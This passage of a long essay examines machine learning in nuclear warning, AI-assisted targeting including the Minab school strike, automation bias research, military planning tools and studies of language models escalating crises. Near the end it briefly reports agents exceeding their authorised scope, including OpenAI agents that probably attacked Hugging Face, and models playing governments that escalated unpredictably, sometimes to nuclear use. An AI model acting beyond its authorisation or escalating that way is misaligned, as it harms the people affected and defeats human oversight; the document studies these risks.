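### Sunlight on clouds and a research rocket

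The best-known Soviet false alarm happened just after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow. Computers there reported that satellites had detected one American land-based missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He explained in later interviews that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that radar had detected nothing. The last reason was weaker than it sounds, because missiles fired from the United States would not yet have been within radar range. Petrov said afterwards that he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false.

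Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. All five reported launches came from this one error, so the later ones added little evidence to the first. By most accounts, the alarm reached the headquarters of the warning forces but not the political leaders. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has questioned the popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a war, arguing that his superiors would have wanted radar confirmation before advising a launch. Still, a more credulous officer would have passed a serious warning up the chain at a very bad time, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner.

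On 25 January 1995 an alarm did reach a head of state. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected it, and its early path looked like that of a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. A single missile could have been meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Similarly, the American notice about signalling charges in 1962 had not reached the Soviet submarines.

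President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal for authorising a launch, for the first time. He consulted his defence minister and chief of staff by telephone while officers followed the rocket, and within minutes they could see that it was flying away from Russia. Some specialists suspect Yeltsin of exaggerating the episode during an unpopular war in Chechnya. The radar had correctly detected a real rocket, so a more accurate sensor would not have prevented the alarm, but the foreign ministry could have prevented it by passing on the letter about the launch.

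### The Soviet model of the balance of power

The Soviet Union also tried to detect preparations for an attack before anyone launched a missile. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet security service, the KGB, gave it the "main objective" of not missing an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The intelligence programme began in 1981 and became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, later described the signs Moscow told its officers to look for, such as lights burning late in ministries and appeals for blood donors. He said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported these signs because Moscow wanted them. Their reports then reached people who did take the danger seriously.

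RYAN also had a computer model, which the American advisory board called VRYAN. The KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and started using it in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. About 200 employees entered fresh data, including secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour force and currency reserves. The model combined 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, economic and political factors its designers considered decisive in the Second World War.

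The output was a single score for Soviet power, relative to a combined American power fixed at 100. The experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, but preferred 70 to allow a margin. They considered anything below 40 dangerously weak. They had expected the score to rise with technical progress, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. The Politburo reportedly received the results every month.

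The score measured relative strength, and the KGB analysts assumed that an American government with decisive superiority might be tempted to attack. But a stagnating Soviet economy would have lowered the score whether or not anyone in Washington was planning a war. A falling score was therefore weak evidence of a coming attack, because it was almost as likely without one. The KGB also could not test the danger line of 40, because no nuclear power had ever launched a nuclear strike on another. The board suspected that a single number still appealed to Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers.

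It is unclear how much the model influenced them. The board found no sign that the armed forces had linked it to their operational plans. A partly censored passage in the review mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the censored words may qualify the claim or attribute it to someone.

The most disputed evidence concerns Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which staffs practised releasing nuclear weapons. During the exercise, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. American intelligence estimates of May and August 1984 dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda and said that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of conflict. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that some Soviet leaders had probably feared war and that assessments given to the president had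 understated the risk.

The board also found that American officials knew too little about what their own side was doing. Commanders had wide freedom in how they ran exercises, and many officials said they could not match secret American activity with the Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. During Able Archer, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. When Soviet forces went on alert, the American officers in charge of the exercise did nothing. The board considered this the right choice but said the officers had made it "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

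Its proposed remedy was for analysts to set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it was, and separately estimate the harm if the government wrongly rejected it, instead of giving one firm conclusion. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought that the Soviet leaders were bluffing, but wrongly assuming a bluff would have been far more dangerous than taking one too seriously.

The historian Simon Miles argued in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020) that the danger was much smaller than the board believed. Using archives from the former Warsaw Pact, he found that its intelligence services understood Able Archer to be an exercise and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that November. In his account, RYAN was still being set up and was not ready to drive a decision for war. An earlier CIA study (1997) was closer to the board's view, concluding that RYAN reflected genuine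 fears and was not merely disinformation.

Miles makes a strong case against the popular story that Able Archer nearly started a war, but a weaker one against the claim that some Soviet leaders had come to fear a surprise attack in the early 1980s. The second case is weaker because documents in the National Security Archive's 2018 collection show such fears "to varying degrees" in the Politburo, the armed forces and the intelligence services. The board called its own interpretation plausible and its evidence incomplete. Nobody has shown that the model's score changed a Soviet decision.

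### Machine learning in nuclear warning

Governments have disclosed little about machine learning in their nuclear warning and command systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he thought this was likely to happen over the next decade. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. He did not make clear which decisions he meant. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not rule out AI in warning systems.

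*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) lists several proposed uses for software: identifying launches in sensor data, spotting preparations for a launch, and helping choose a response. Supporters of these uses expect fewer errors and, because software works quickly, more time for the leader to decide. Shanahan accepts that better detection and more consistent tracking could make a crisis more stable.

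Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would gain time from faster processing. Even if the software is accurate on average, a rare false alarm could be catastrophic, so officers would have to check every alarm. Checking takes longer if nobody can explain how the model reached its result, and may use up the minutes saved. The American false alarms support this. In November 1979 the computers displayed the attack immediately, and officers spent the next minutes finding out whether it was real. They would have gained little from faster detection and more from faster checking. A program could have flagged that 220 missiles were shown landing when no sensor had seen them, but this would require only a simple rule, not machine learning.

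AI can also affect a nuclear decision without being part of the warning system. Image-recognition software might count missile launchers leaving their garrisons, and a language model might help an analyst draft the morning's assessment. That assessment would change how likely a president thought an attack was before any alarm sounded. In the illustration above, raising that starting chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 raised the probability of an attack after one alarm from 9% to 91%. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, since leaders may otherwise not know that it has shaped their beliefs.

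Developers have no recordings of a nuclear missile attack to train such systems on, because no country has ever launched one, and more computing power cannot solve this problem. They can use test launches, conventional missile attacks and simulations, but tests usually involve a few missiles on familiar routes, and simulations contain their authors' guesses about what an enemy would do. Nobody could therefore measure the illustration's 99% detection rate for a real attack.

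False alarms are easier to study because warning systems record ordinary events every day. But 3,000 independent trials without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000 under conditions like those in the trials. The sunlight of September 1983 and the Norwegian rocket were dangerous because they were unusual. Developers could now train a model on both cases, but not on unfamiliar events that have yet to happen.

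Training on simulated data could also make false alarms harder to recognise. The display of November 1979 was a simulation designed to look like a Soviet attack. A model trained on similar simulations would probably have classified it as an attack with high confidence, and officers prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, might have taken that as confirmation. The officers in 1979 recognised the error because separate satellite and radar reports showed no attack. If a future system used one model to interpret both, or two models trained on the same simulations, a single mistake could cause both a satellite alarm and a radar alarm.

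## AI-assisted targeting and human approval

Armed forces disclose little about their use of machine learning in nuclear warning, but much more is public about its use in choosing targets for conventional weapons. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. One of the buildings they hit was a primary school. Analysts, lawyers and commanders had reviewed the target, so the usual assurance that a human decides was true in this case.

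### Inside the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military units, beginning with software that searched drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. The project led to a platform called the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the platform using official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, but that figure relies entirely on extending Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

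Maven begins by collecting data. The version used by US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. A targeting staff may need drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, which analysts used to gather from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

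Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst is supposed to confirm or reject each one. Some filter of this kind is hard to avoid because there are so many pictures. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images.

Detection matters most for things that move, such as missile launchers. Fixed sites such as barracks and headquarters can reach a strike list through the target database, where analysts have recorded over many years what stands at each location. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which summarises a CNN investigation, the Pentagon has two such databases, the old Modernized Integrated Database and MARS, which uses AI and will eventually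 replace the older one. If a database record is wrong, Maven passes the error on to all its users.

Planners next decide what to hit first and with which weapon. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven for both decisions. The choice of weapon is better documented. An algorithm lists the aircraft or launchers that could reach the target, and a user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS describes no comparable method for ranking targets.

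The legal functions CSIS describes in Maven are narrow. A language model helps staff look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies and process requests for it. Military lawyers still take part in the separate task of reviewing whether a strike is lawful. Once a commander has approved the target, a Maven user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that targeting used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next by hand. That was slow, but each transfer gave someone another chance to look at the target. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors people caught that way.

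Most of the published figures for Maven's speed and staffing come from people who built, bought or used it. In the most striking example, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, working in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes this as a hundredfold saving of time, but the assessment that CSIS quotes compares only performance and numbers of people. The smaller cell was also tested only in exercises, which are easier than war.

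An anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's image models, told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran a tenfold increase on what was possible before, and thinks targeting can be this fast without becoming less rigorous. None of these figures measures how many of the targets were correct.

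The published accuracy figures are older and less favourable. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, against 84% for human analysts, and under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. The system has probably improved since. A single percentage also does not show whether the software missed tanks or mistook lorries for tanks, and those errors have very different consequences. More importantly, the figures cover only detection, and even a model with a perfect score would not by itself have corrected a wrong entry in the target database.

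Israel's use of such tools in Gaza had already made them widely known. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender searches databases for people who may be militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It also reported that officers knew about one mark in ten was wrong, which would mean some 3,700 people, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as aids for analysts. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting, think that the 20-second claim was probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected a level of confidence that commanders had accepted. If they are right, the most important human decision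 was choosing that level, which then applied to thousands of cases.

### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on a Saturday, which is a school day there. Bloomberg published the fullest account of the causes in September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times also ran it as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The account relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report, so outsiders cannot check the account against it.

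Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, and Amnesty International reported 156 deaths, including 120 children. Airwars, which records victims by name and age, puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100 in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

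The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the compound and the school had its own entrance. A picture from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The American database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

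The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that The New York Times found targeting staff had used a satellite image that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures, because an image from 2019 should have shown the school.

An American intelligence analyst did notice the changes in 2019 but logged a note about them in a system with no connection to the main database, so the note never reached the people who built the strike list. Israeli officers had a similar problem in 2022, when they read Hamas's attack plan without knowing that an earlier version existed.

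The planners also had a warning in the target databases, which marked some Iranian records as out of date and in need of review. Three people familiar with the process told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes on some of these targets anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. But the marking may have been little help in judging any particular target. International Business Times UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* reports that the intelligence on many of the added targets was more than ten years old. A warning that applies to much of a list does not help commanders tell a school from a radar station, and they could have heeded it only by shortening the list or delaying the attack.

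The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The New Indian Express reports that talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before, and staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. Planners had also added hundreds of locations to the target lists in the preceding weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

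Analysts first updated the records of mobile missile launchers and aircraft, because these were an immediate threat to American forces, and gave fixed sites a lower priority. This was sensible, but the bombing began before they had caught up on the fixed sites. The Guard's naval arm ranked high on Central Command's list, and Maven listed the Minab site as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had done in minutes much of the list-making that used to take a staff hours.

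Some people at Central Command expected Maven to catch stale or contradictory information, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not cover.

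Since the strike, Palantir has built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. This suggests that the check that users had imagined was technically possible, though it does not prove that the company was at fault before.

Central Command's civilian-protection team did not review the Minab site either, partly because the command had decided not to involve it in planning. Allam reports in *The US built a blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* that the Pentagon once assigned around 200 people to protecting civilians. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of them, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have raised doubts, though the team's tasks included mapping the civilians around a target.

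Every later reviewer therefore started from the same wrong record. The New Indian Express reported that confidence in the military classification stayed high as intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target.

American forces had made a very similar mistake without machine learning. In May 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, believing the building housed a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved there in 1996, but the databases staff used to check the target lacked its new address. One intelligence officer had doubts, but the strike went ahead. At Minab, AI seems to have mattered mainly because it let staff process far more targets before the deadline, at a time when fewer people were looking for civilians.

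Reports disagree about whether a language model helped choose the targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Anthropic's Claude, part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. The dispute matters for deciding what role such models should have in war, but the site at Minab had been listed in the database as a military facility for years before Claude existed.

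### What the president and the Pentagon said

Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the missiles were American, and a preliminary review in early March found the United States likely responsible. On 7 March President Donald Trump told reporters the strike was "done by Iran". Hegseth, standing next to him, said the matter was under investigation. Trump then backed away from the claim, saying he did not know enough about it. In June he said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. On 14 July he told Fox News he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

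Bloomberg asked when the White House learned that the strike was a mistake, but a senior official declined to answer because the inquiry was still open. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Trump had heard of the early findings when he blamed Iran on 7 March, or did not yet know what his own forces had done.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise-missile base. His description omitted the walls and the separate entrance. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school had been the intended point of impact, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. The mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

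A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike in April, and Central Command has held it since, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. In October, the Straits Times article *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay publication until after the elections. As of late November, the Pentagon had still not explained the strike, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru, summarising an article in The Atlantic.

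### Trusting a machine too much, or too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (errors of omission). If Bloomberg's sources are right, some Central Command staff made an error of omission when they took the lack of an alert from Maven as a sign that a record was current.

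Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that people with this bias may rely on a system even when the evidence contradicts it. The reviewers of the Minab site apparently had no contradictory evidence on their screens, so even a much more sceptical person reading the same record might have approved the site.

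Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is better than human judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft and that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing while men in the control room reported it descending towards them. That could be aversion, but the crew were also fighting Iranian gunboats and could have misread the display without distrusting it.

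US Army Patriot crews trusted their air-defence system too much in Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The computer classified it as an anti-radar missile, and the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The crew, with about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited a little.

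On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer in charge had ordered the launchers only to be made ready, but the battery fired because it was in automatic mode.

A Pentagon advisory board noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot batteries. With that many flights, even a very low error rate was likely to bring down a friendly aircraft. The board thought that training operators to trust the software suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for. In 2003, however, Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying, so an alarm was much less likely to be right than it would have been in a heavy attack. The crews' training had not changed to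 reflect this.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine Army and Navy air-defence incidents alongside accidents involving Tesla cars and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They conclude that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias.

### An experiment with cadets

It is hard to judge how well such training works because few experiments on automation bias have used soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust them too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most.

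In May 2025 Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten partly hidden pictures of aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

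In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct. They counted switching to an algorithm's wrong answer as automation bias and rejecting its correct answer as algorithm aversion. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer from the picture.

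The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and the public 11.6%. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but in both versions the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. The cadets switched more often after advice from a well-tested adviser (8.5%) than from one still under test (4.6%), but whether the adviser was human or machine made no significant difference to them. Both factors had little effect on the public. In the easier rounds, the public followed an algorithm's wrong advice 9% of the time, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to this bias.

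The cadets may have resisted advice more than the public partly because they were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the public were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. Kahn and colleagues say that their tests control for individual differences, but the switching rates above are simple averages. Timing may also have contributed, because the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in between.

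The researchers do not claim to have shown that West Point's teaching caused the result. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets knew more about AI than the public and worried more about its dangers. They were also less likely to think AI was more accurate than humans, which may have made them check more carefully.

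An important difference between the experiment and the review of the Minab site is that participants looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before they heard any advice, whereas the reviewers started with a site already classified as military in the database. A staff could copy the experiment by asking an analyst to describe a site from recent pictures before seeing its classification. The planners in February did not have time to do this for 1,000 targets, but they could have done it for the fixed sites nearest to homes and schools.

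Better software may make such checks more necessary. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen Maven be right several hundred times has good reason to trust it and will probably look less carefully at the next target.

### What an approval shows

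The record of a target's approval identifies an officer who had the authority to refuse and can be held to account, but it shows much less about what that officer knew. Cooper has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Nothing published about Minab contradicts him, but the humans in that review were badly informed even though they had the authority.

Adding reviewers helps only if they use different evidence. Suppose each of five reviewers has an even chance of noticing a wrong record. If they work from separate sources, about 3% of wrong records get past all five. If they all read the same database entry, and whatever misleads one misleads the rest, half get through. The American missile alarms of 1979 ended better because officers could check satellites and radars that did not share the faulty computer's data. At Minab, the closest equivalent to that independent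 evidence was a recent picture of the school, or the analyst's note.

A president or defence secretary who approves a campaign is even further removed from the individual targets. Reading 1,000 target files at five minutes each would take 83 hours, and a politician would not recognise a wrong one. They cannot know whether a particular building on the list is a school, but they can find out roughly how often its records are wrong. If one record in 1,000 were wrong, and the errors were independent of one another, a list of 1,000 targets would have a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. If one in 100 were wrong, it would contain about ten. A leader who orders the strikes accepts some expected number of mistakes, even if nobody has calculated it.

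Staff can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of records against new pictures. The sample would need to be large, since finding no errors in 300 records would still be consistent with a rate of up to about ten in 1,000. Simpler questions would also have been useful in February. The databases already marked old records, so a defence secretary could have asked how many of the first day's targets carried that mark, and which of them were buildings that would still be there a week later.

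Leaving those buildings for later would have been a military disadvantage. The Revolutionary Guard could have moved people and equipment out of them, and the administration wanted to cripple Iran's forces before they could hit back. But weighing that disadvantage against the risk of killing civilians is a political judgement, and civilian leaders had set the scale and timing of the attack. There is little sign at Minab of what Feaver calls shirking. Officers were working hard to deliver what their civilian superiors had demanded, and some ignored the warnings on the records to do it on time.

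The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets hit in the campaign's first weeks, according to 72news.ru, and many of them presumably came from the same databases. A civilian deciding in early March whether to let the strikes continue would have benefited most from knowing whether anyone had rechecked the remaining records. The Pentagon has not said whether anyone did.

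## AI tools that draft plans and advise in a crisis

Palantir sells Maven for planning as well as targeting. According to CSIS, the company's documentation lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among the platform's six basic functions. A bad plan is harder to catch than a bad target. A recent photograph of Minab would have shown a school, but staffs cannot use a photograph to check whether calling up reservists would deter a neighbour or provoke it. They have to judge a plan largely by argument, and language models, which developers train on text to answer questions and draft documents, easily produce persuasive arguments.

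### From a request to a recommendation

Suppose the invented prime minister again faces troops massing on the frontier, and this time the general staff has a planning tool. An officer asks it for three courses of action by six o'clock. Along with the request, the model receives standing instructions written by the supplier or the defence ministry. These precede every request and set, for example, the format of the answer and the topics to avoid. The officer may never have read them. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the software also searches the ministry's files and adds only the passages that seem relevant. If the search misses the railway section's note that each district's trains depend on the others, the model will draft a plan without it.

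The model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next one, and the software picks from these. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely one. Repeating a request gives nearly the same plan when the temperature is near zero, and more varied plans as it rises. Newer models first write out intermediate reasoning, which often improves the result. But this process doesn't test whether the trains would arrive unless the staff has connected the model to a separate simulation.

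The tool proposes a full call-up, a call-up in two border districts, or reinforcing the frontier with regular troops only. It leaves out other options, such as warning the depots to prepare without calling anyone up. The model may never have written those options down, in which case nobody can look up why they are missing.

Many staffs then score each option against several criteria, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. A tool can supply the scores and the weights within seconds. The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

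| Option | Readiness | Avoiding escalation | Total with readiness at 60% | Total with readiness at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full call-up | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Two border districts | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Regular troops only | 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The full call-up ranks first if readiness counts for 60% and last if it counts for 40%, even though the facts about the neighbour and the army are the same. Weighing readiness against the risk of war is a political choice, but here the weights may come from a template or the model. The scores are also uncertain and might change if the officer ran the request again.

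Finally, the officer corrects the obvious errors and has the tool shorten the draft to one page. The shortened version will probably leave out the weights and the sentence saying that the two-district option depends on spare trains. The prime minister reads that the staff recommends a full call-up. An adviser could find out how the staff reached that recommendation only if somebody had kept the standing instructions, the list of documents, the weights and the first draft.

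### What the Pentagon is building

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) names seven "pace-setting projects", with first demonstrations due within six months.

Agent Network, the project closest to crisis planning, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps without asking for approval at each one) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry is to speed up AI-enabled simulation. Project Grant is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memorandum does not specify the kind of pressure. A civilian overseer would want to know,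 because the adversary might mistake it for preparation to attack. The remaining projects include work on swarms and on turning intelligence into weapons faster, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*.

GenAI.mil is the most widely available of the seven. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and under the memorandum it is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at every level of classification. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentions plans to add Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on classified and unclassified networks. GenAI.mil is a general chatbot service, so it can enter crisis planning without anyone deciding that it should. An officer might use it to draft an option, and an aide to the defence secretary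 might use it the same evening to shorten the briefing.

Thunderforge, by contrast, is a dedicated planning tool. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave the company Scale AI a prototype contract for it. Scale AI said that AI agents would help staffs write plans and test them in simulations, starting with the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The company was describing intended uses, so its announcement is not evidence that either command has relied on Thunderforge in a crisis.

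Machine-made intelligence has already reached the top of the American government. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures, introduced a standard template for products that no person had worked on. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency's director at the time, Frank Whitworth, said the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders needed to understand the label. In remarks that Station HYPO reposted, he called such a product "100 percent machine-generated" and suggested that no other American intelligence agency routinely used a warning of this kind.

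Later in 2025 Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders fully machine-generated intelligence written with language models. It is unclear whether this happened. In May 2026 his successor, Lieutenant General Michelle Bredenkamp, was still "working to finalize" the agency's plan for using AI, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). On 16 June one of her senior officers, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, described a more traditional process, in which software searches an image and an analyst then works out what it means. MeriTalk's article on his speech, *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, doesn't mention a launch of the machine-generated intelligence.

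The NGA's label is a useful precaution, but it does not show how often such products are wrong. A staff officer can also leave the label out when copying the finding into a summary.

Hegseth's memorandum puts speed ahead of most other concerns. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how reliably a system does what its users intend. It calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of their public release and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. Managers must measure how quickly they deploy the tools, how much people use them, how they affect missions and how "objective" the models are. The memorandum includes no measure of how often the advice is wrong. It also puts at risk the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, which could make it harder to keep a staff working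 without AI for comparison.

All this is civilian control, since Hegseth is a civilian appointee with the authority to accept these risks, and the monthly progress reports go to other civilian appointees. But those reports focus on speed, so they may not show whether a tool is ready for a crisis. Developers themselves were surprised in 2026 by agents that exceeded their authorised scope. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked the software company Hugging Face.

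### Language models as heads of government

Researchers have mostly studied language models in crises by putting them in charge of invented governments. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play out a 14-day crisis among eight countries. Elbaum and Panter describe and reuse this design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

In each of Rivera's games, a single model controlled all eight countries. The game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and the researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated from every starting point, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one not trained with reinforcement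 learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. The five models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, are long out of date, and the study now matters mainly because others have built on it.

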